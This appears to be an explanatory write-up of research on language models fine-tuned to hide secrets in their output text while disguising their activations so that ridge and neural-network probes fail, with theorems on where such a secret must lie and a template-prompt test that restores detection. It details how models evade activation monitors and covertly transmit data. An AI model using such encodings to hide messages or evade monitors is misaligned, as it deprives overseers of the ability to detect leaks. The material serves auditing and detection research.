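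Further training made both probes fail on all five models, which continued to send their secrets. Other researchers have also produced models whose activations a particular detector does not flag as unusual. However, functional attribution caught one such model that a Mahalanobis detector often missed.

Even if a disguise works against these probes, the receiver can still decode the text, so anyone else who has the code can too. The models' output probabilities must also still change with the secret.

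### Where a disguised secret has to go

The researchers use information theory to ask what a successful disguise must look like. They divide a model's activations into a content part, which shows what the text is about, and a residual part, which depends only on the prompt's residual freedom (the choices of wording left open once its meaning is fixed). For example, "Can you help me plan my trip?" and "I need some help planning a trip" have the same content but different wording.

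Suppose the content part looks exactly as it would in the original model, whatever the secret is. Then it reveals nothing about the secret. The residual part alone also reveals nothing, because the secret was chosen at random, independently of the wording. But the two parts together determine the text, and the receiver can recover the secret from the text, so the secret must lie in their combination.

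A single secret bit shows how this is possible. Let the content part contain a random bit a and the residual part a random bit b, and let the secret be 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. This operation is called XOR. The sender in the weather example used it to encrypt the message with a key, and here the prompt's wording takes the place of that key. Someone who sees only a or only b still has an even chance of guessing the secret wrong, but someone who sees both knows it.

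Theorem 1 of the paper makes this general. Write S for the secret, C for the content, A for the content part of the activations and B for the residual part. Let I stand for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the receiver is left with at most δ bits of uncertainty about the secret, then:

I(A, B; S) − I(A; S) − I(B; S) ≥ H(S | C) − δ

The left-hand side is the information available only from the combination. In the XOR example, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

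In the disguised Qwen3 8B, at least 23 bits of the secret must lie in the combination if the theorem's assumptions hold. The secret is chosen at random from 81 million, so it has about 26.3 bits of entropy, and knowing the content does not reduce this. The receiver got 98.7% of the transmitted bits right, which leaves at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty for each of the 32, or 3.2 bits in total to subtract from the 26.3.

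This would explain why the probes failed. No weighted sum of a and b can predict whether they differ, so ridge regression learns nothing from them. A neural-network probe can learn the rule, but it has to find the right pair among the more than eight million in a layer with 4,096 activations. Enlarging this probe made little difference in the experiments, except at very large sizes on Phi-4.

The theorem describes an ideal disguise, but the experiments show only that two kinds of probe failed. The division into two parts is also a simplification. The paper acknowledges that a transformer's activations in principle preserve everything in the prompt, including the secret, but treats these traces of it as too faint to detect. It also says that a strong enough detector with access to both parts could recover the secret even if the content part looked perfectly normal.

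### Taking away the freedom

If the disguise uses the prompt's wording as a key, an auditor can attack it by making the key too short. In the weather example, hiding two message bits took two key bits. Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to activations. If the secret is still recoverable from the text, then:

I(S; A | C) ≥ H(S | C) − δ − H(B | A, C)

The last term is the residual freedom once the content part is known. If it were 10 bits, at least 13 of the secret's 23 bits calculated above would be visible in the content part, so that part could no longer look exactly as it does in the original model.

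To test this, the researchers wrote prompts from a fixed template, such as "Can you help me plan my trip?", and changed only the activity and the object. They put 2,000 prompts in each batch and gradually raised the number that followed the template from 250 to all 2,000, filling the rest with varied prompts. For each batch, they retrained the probes and compared the disguised model with the original.

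The probes recovered more of the secret from the disguised models as the share of template prompts rose. For all five models, both kinds of probe gave results clearly different from those for the original model, so detection worked again. The models still leaked secrets on template prompts, transmitting 52% to 77% of them completely, compared with 58% to 79% on varied prompts.

A high score on narrow prompts is evidence of a leak only if the original model scores much lower on the same prompts. In another test, the researchers kept the whole prompt the same and changed only the secret. Even the original models' activations then revealed a great deal about the secret, because nothing else varied.

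The result fits Theorem 2 but does not prove that the theorem explains it. The researchers did not measure how much residual freedom the template removed. The disguise may have worked on varied prompts but not carried over to such a narrow set. The theorem also guarantees only that the content part contains some information about the secret when the content is held fixed. It does not guarantee that a simple probe can extract that information from prompts on many topics. No experiment has tried the template test on an adversary who expected it.

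### What an auditor needs

Like the test in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, the template test relies on secrets planted by the auditor and judges a whole model rather than single answers. The template test also requires the auditor to control the wording of the prompts. Once the model is in use, users choose their own wording, which restores the freedom that the template removed. The researchers list partial disclosure as another open question, since a user may publish only part of the text that carries the message.

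However, some services restrict the wording. A bank that puts every loan application into the same standard prompt has removed much of the remaining freedom, even if it wasn't planning an audit. An anomaly detector fitted to that service would also have less ordinary variation to allow for, which might make a hidden encoding easier to notice. Nobody appears to have tested this.
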